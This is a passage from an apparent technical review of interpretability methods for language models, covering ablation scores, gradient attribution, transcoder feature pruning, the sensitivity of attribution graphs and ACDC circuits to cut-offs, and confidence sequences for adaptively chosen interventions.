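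The two accounts can both be right about the same head. If $\text{own}_r$ and $\gamma_r$ cancel at $\lambda = 1$, the head has no effect in the intact model and a growing effect as the signal weakens, which is the pattern co-ablation is designed to detect. The accounts differ on components that strongly oppose the main signal in the intact model. The contribution of one neuron in Gemma 2 9B rose from −2.1 to 3.9 as the main signal weakened and reversed, so it was zero at some dose in between. A score that measures growth in the size of an effect would be negative at that dose, and co-ablation could reject a component that was compensating strongly. Recording the sign of each effect would avoid this.

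### Gradients and joint effects

Ablating tens of thousands of latents one by one is slow, which makes gradient methods attractive. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, these methods predicted the sign of single-latent ablation effects well. Gong and colleagues found that exact single ablation did slightly worse than attribution patching on backups, so most of the gradient methods' failures there aren't due to approximation error. They also computed a gradient score with and without the name movers, and the difference between the two reached 0.938, almost the same as exact co-ablation.

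Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, found a similar problem when selecting features from cross-layer transcoders. These transcoders replace a model's MLP blocks with sparse features that can each write to several later layers. The method ranks the features by a gradient score and keeps the top $K$ on each prompt. Features just below the cut-off may be weak alone but useful in combination with others.

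Their correction takes the features near the cut-off and pairs each with eight features already selected. It measures how much more the two recover together than separately, and moves a feature up if the difference is positive. The table shows how far the pruned model's predictions were from the original's on Llama 3.2 1B, measured by KL divergence, where lower is better:

| Selection method | $K = 50$ | $K = 100$ | $K = 200$ |
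|---|---|---|---|
| Patching one feature at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Gradient score | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| Gradient score with pair correction | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 |

The correction helps at 50 features but has no visible effect at 200. Chen and colleagues estimate that 50 features chosen with the correction do as well as 75 chosen without it. Those 50 still recover only about 30% of the model's preference for the correct name.

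The first row is more surprising because it uses real interventions, yet hardly improves with a longer list. Chen and colleagues found that the transcoders are very robust to changes in single features. Most features therefore have almost no effect when patched alone, and the ranking contains little information below the first few dozen.

### Graphs that depend on a cut-off

An attribution graph applies the gradient method to the connections between latents as well as to the output. Each edge is an estimate of how much a change in one latent would change another at a later layer. The graph usually includes only latents that are active before the intervention.

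In a TopK autoencoder, a small change in score can push a latent across the cut-off and make its value jump. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, zeroed single latents in five public pairs of autoencoders for adjacent layers of small Pythia models. The set of active latents at the next layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases. When it changed, the latents that entered or left the set accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change.

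A standard graph predicts that no latents will become active or inactive. Li's alternative adds the predicted change to every latent's score, active or not, then reapplies the cut-off. On one pair of autoencoders, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

When Li converted the predicted latents back into activations and tested them on subject–verb agreement, the more accurate graph predicted the change in the model's output less well than the standard graph did. The latents that switched on or off abruptly implied a larger change in the activations than actually occurred. Some of the edges that a graph gains or loses at the cut-off therefore describe the autoencoder more than the language model. The problem is much smaller with ReLU autoencoders, whose latents rise gradually from zero. In those autoencoders, latents that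 crossed zero accounted for about 5% of the change.

Cut-offs also affect the circuits researchers find by patching. ACDC, a widely used method, repeatedly deletes the connection with the smallest measured effect. Makou and colleagues used it to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one simple task, copying a token that appeared earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were and ran each extraction three times.

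The circuits had different connections, even between repeated runs on tokens of the same frequency, but they worked about equally well on all the prompts. In every model larger than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues suggest that when several routes are redundant, a small difference in measured effect determines which one stays in the circuit. The lasso chooses between duplicate features in a similarly arbitrary way. A connection's absence from one extracted circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

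Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This gives a more stable circuit, but it can miss redundant routes when different runs pick different ones and none appears often enough to be kept. Stability selection has the same problem with correlated features.

### Confidence when interventions are chosen along the way

Researchers often look at early results, test more of the interventions that seem interesting, and stop when the answer looks clear. This makes ordinary confidence intervals invalid. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts two statistical tools to address the problem.

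A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each test, which all contain the true average at once with, say, 95% probability. The researcher can then stop at any time. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version has a half-width after $n$ tests of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2},$$

with $\delta = 0.05$. After 1,000 tests this is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for an interval of the same type whose sample size the researcher fixed in advance. A refined version that exploits low variance needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

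The second tool is importance weighting, which lets the researcher test suspected failures more often. If they test an intervention ten times as often as the stated plan would, each result counts for a tenth as much. Some of the tests must still follow the stated plan to keep the weights bounded. If half of them do, the simple interval becomes twice as wide.

The plan has to specify which interventions the average covers. Asiaee gives the example of swapping each internal variable with probability 0.1 or 0.5, which tests an explanation under mild or severe disruption. In the redundant pair, changing the ablation rate can change each component's average effect from 0.05 to 0.5. Both figures are correct, and a narrow interval around either would be valid.

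A confidence sequence for one component also doesn't account for the researcher having picked that component as the best of many. The researcher can address this with the corrections for multiple comparisons in Asiaee, or by selecting components on one set of prompts and testing them on another. Neither method helps if the ablation pushes the model into states it never reaches on natural text, because the interval describes the average effect of whatever intervention the researcher chose.
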